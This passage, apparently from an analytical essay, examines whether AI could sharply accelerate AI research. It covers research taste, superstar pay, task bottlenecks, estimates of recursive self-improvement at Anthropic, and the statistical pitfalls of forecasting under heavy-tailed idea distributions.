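*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* defends large extrapolations. The best researchers have brains and experience much like those of their colleagues, yet apparently far better taste. The paper argues that if such small differences matter so much, people are probably nowhere near the limit. This is a reasonable argument against a limit just above the best human, but it gives little guidance on where the limit is. It also assumes that the large differences between researchers are due to taste, when some may come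 from luck or reputation.

Whether better taste could drive progress without any growth in computing power depends on a simple comparison:

1. Suppose each doubling of effective compute doubles taste m times.
2. Suppose also that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard.
3. With computing power and the number of experiments fixed, a doubling of software efficiency multiplies its own growth rate by 2^(m − β).
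4. If m is larger than β, progress keeps speeding up through taste alone, until it approaches the limit.

With one modeller's settings, 38% of simulations met this condition. Because m is proportional to sigma, an error in the human figure also affects the comparison. If sigma were half as large, m would be too.

The model also averages taste across a company's researchers. The average is 1.09, so replacing everyone with AI at the 99.9th percentile would raise the company's taste 3.4-fold. But a company may already let its best researchers choose most experiments. If someone at the 99.9th percentile already chose all of them, AI with the same taste would not improve the choices.

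### What superstar pay shows

Pay seems to be better evidence of talent than a survey of 12 people. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over 100 times as much as an average postdoc. If pay reflected ability, copying the best researchers would be very valuable.

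Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can produce such gaps. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the *superstar effect*. It arises when one person's work can reach a huge market and quantity can't easily replace quality. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by only 0.12 seconds but got far more attention than the runner-up, and two slower sprinters could not have replaced him.

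AI research fits both conditions. If a model earns a company $20 billion a year, a researcher who makes it 1% more valuable adds $200 million a year. If the next-best candidate would have made it 0.9% more valuable, the company would pay up to $20 million a year extra for the better researcher. Competition between companies can raise pay further, and some of the pay may be for trade secrets or for managing a team.

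Because testing is limited, a company can't simply hire more people. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would still get about two useful results from the same ten experiments.

In this example, a superstar is only 1.5 times as productive, so copying one would raise the laboratory's output by half. Epoch AI's argument shows that high pay is poor evidence of large differences in ability, but not that the differences are this small, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly. The mild spread in the AI Futures Model is therefore compatible with enormous differences in pay.

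### When other steps hold research back

Having ideas is only one part of research. In a model that covers all the steps, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows how little progress may speed up when AI improves only some of them. (He is not the Jones who modelled ideas as recipes.)

In one of his main cases, research output depends on the *harmonic average* of the output of all the tasks, which gives the weakest tasks the most influence. The limit on progress then follows from costs:

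1. Let c be what it costs to produce one unit of output at a task. The cheapest plan spends money on each task in proportion to √c.
2. The total cost of a given amount of research is then proportional to the square of the sum of all the √c.
3. Suppose machines account for a third of spending. They then contribute a third of that sum.
4. If machines become infinitely productive, their tasks cost nothing and two-thirds of the sum remains. The cost of research falls to (2/3)², or 44%, so the same budget buys 2.25 times as much progress.

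AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator. If it performed only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely intelligent AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.44. Machines that were ten times better at all of those tasks would speed it up by a factor of 1.7.

The share of human research tasks that AI takes over matters much more than how good it is at the tasks machines already do. If AI is infinitely good at everything machines do, progress is up to four times as fast when it also takes over a quarter of what researchers do, and up to 225 times as fast when it takes over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is.

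These multiples apply to the initial speed-up from a fixed budget. Later gains are smaller where progress makes further progress harder, as Bloom and colleagues found in many fields. The multiples also depend heavily on how well one task can substitute for another, which is hard to measure. Jones expects the limits to be severe in drug development and particle physics but much weaker in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

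A bottleneck and a thin tail separately reduce the gain. If research output means the number of ideas tested, multiplying it by 2.25 improves the best idea by 50% under a power-law tail with alpha 2, but by only 12% under an exponential tail with 1,000 earlier draws. A forecaster who models only the bottleneck will overestimate how much the best idea improves.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They multiply the productivity of the stages to get the productivity of science. Weakness at any stage lowers the total, but the formula doesn't impose a ceiling like the one in Jones's model. Taken literally, it implies that a tenfold improvement in generating ideas raises output tenfold, even if testing is no better. So two models that both emphasise bottlenecks can give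 very different forecasts.

Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain necessary at some stages for perhaps ten years, especially where data are scarce, and their model assumes this. They think AI may help a great deal with designs, as it has with protein structures, and less with choosing questions.

AI may also change which ideas companies try. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, companies choose between combining closely related ideas and combining distant ones, which fail more often but lead to bigger advances. Automating a few research tasks encourages distant combinations. Beyond a certain point, more automation can have the opposite effect, because competitors innovate so fast that a big advance doesn't stay profitable for long. A forecast that holds the distribution of ideas fixed leaves out these effects.

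### When better AI speeds up AI research

AI research differs from other fields because its results can improve the AI doing the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without growth in computing power or staff. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

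By one estimate from past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, and 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The feedback sustains itself if each 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. They base this on a report by Anthropic's researchers that AI had made them four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a period they match to a rise of 16 points since early 2025. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers almost 12 times as productive.

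The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers were judging their own productivity. Kwa (2026) instead used an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge. He calculated that AI coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If output exactly doubled over the same 16 points, the increase would be only 4% per point.

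The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates. The table gives the threshold for each estimate, assuming that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
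| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise every figure in the last column. Naam is much more sceptical, concluding in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times on the main estimates of Cunningham and colleagues.

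The paper's calculation implicitly includes a tail. In Kortum's model, 1% more research eventually improves the best idea by 1/alpha percent, so a return of 1% corresponds to an alpha of 1. With an alpha of 2, the threshold would be 31% a point. However, the 1% return was measured from past progress and, as with computer chips, may reflect improvements that multiply together rather than a heavy tail.

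Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold for long. A program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed by using them better. Similarly, if two processes each take half of the computing power and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as with running finished models more efficiently, and less with new model designs. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

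After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found no conclusive evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core stages of training entirely on its own.

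A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* point to the redactions and to rapidly growing spending on computing power. The apple-picking model could also explain why a few much stronger models might bring a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

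### Wide forecasts and misleading records

Even a forecaster who knew the right model and the exact tail would have to give a wide range. The randomness in the best of K draws comes from the exponential variable ε, which lies between 0.051 and 3.0 with 90% probability. Under a Pareto tail, the best draw is proportional to ε^(−1/alpha), so the top of its 90% range is 58^(1/alpha) times the bottom.

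| Distribution of idea value | Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom, 1,000 draws | The same, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Pareto, alpha 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Pareto, alpha 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Exponential | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Under a Pareto tail, more draws don't narrow the range of likely values for the best idea. At alpha 2, luck can change the value of the best idea by much more than the 1.9-fold improvement from the AI ideas in the first example. If one laboratory has those AI ideas and an otherwise identical one doesn't, the one without them still has a 22% chance of finding the better idea, because it makes 22% of their combined draws.

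A forecast of the average over many separate problems can be more precise than a forecast for one problem. At alpha 3, the value of the best idea for one problem typically varies by about 70% of its average, but the average over 100 problems varies by only about 7%. At alpha 2 or less, averaging narrows the range much more slowly.

Forecasters also have to estimate the tail. The standard error of an estimated alpha is roughly alpha divided by the square root of the number of values in the tail. With 20 values and an estimate of 2, the true alpha could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that range, ten times as many draws would make the best idea between 2.2 and 8 times as good, and a thousand times as many would make it between 11 and almost 500 times as good.

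When a forecast averages over several plausible tails, the heaviest ones dominate the average. If a thousand times as many ideas are drawn, the best idea improves 100-fold when the tail exponent alpha is 1.5, but only tenfold when alpha is 3. A forecaster who gives the two values equal odds expects a 55-fold improvement on average. That is far from either result, so reporting only the average hides an important disagreement.

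Comparing short records of successes can be just as misleading. Suppose people and AI each produce 100 ideas, and the AI ideas again have half the value. At alpha 2, AI has a 20% chance of producing the best of the 200, in which case an observer who compared only the best idea from each side would rank the two wrongly. Under an exponential tail, that chance is about 2%.

Comparing typical ideas is more reliable because the logarithm of a Pareto variable has a thin tail. With 100 ideas on each side, halving the value of every idea on one side shifts that side's average logarithm by about ten standard errors. But this comparison predicts which side will find the best idea only if both distributions have the same shape, which a sample of 100 can't establish.

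A forecaster can have a good record for years while ignoring rare breakthroughs. Suppose a field makes one unit of progress every year and has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough worth another 50. A forecaster who always predicts one unit has a 59% chance of being exactly right five years in a row, but average progress is six units a year, six times the forecast.

At least one forecast of AI's effect on AI research has already been too low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. One miss doesn't show that progress has a heavy tail, since steadily strengthening feedback could also have produced it. But it suggests that Greenblatt's range was too narrow, because the top of that range was the lowest speed-up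 METR considers plausible.
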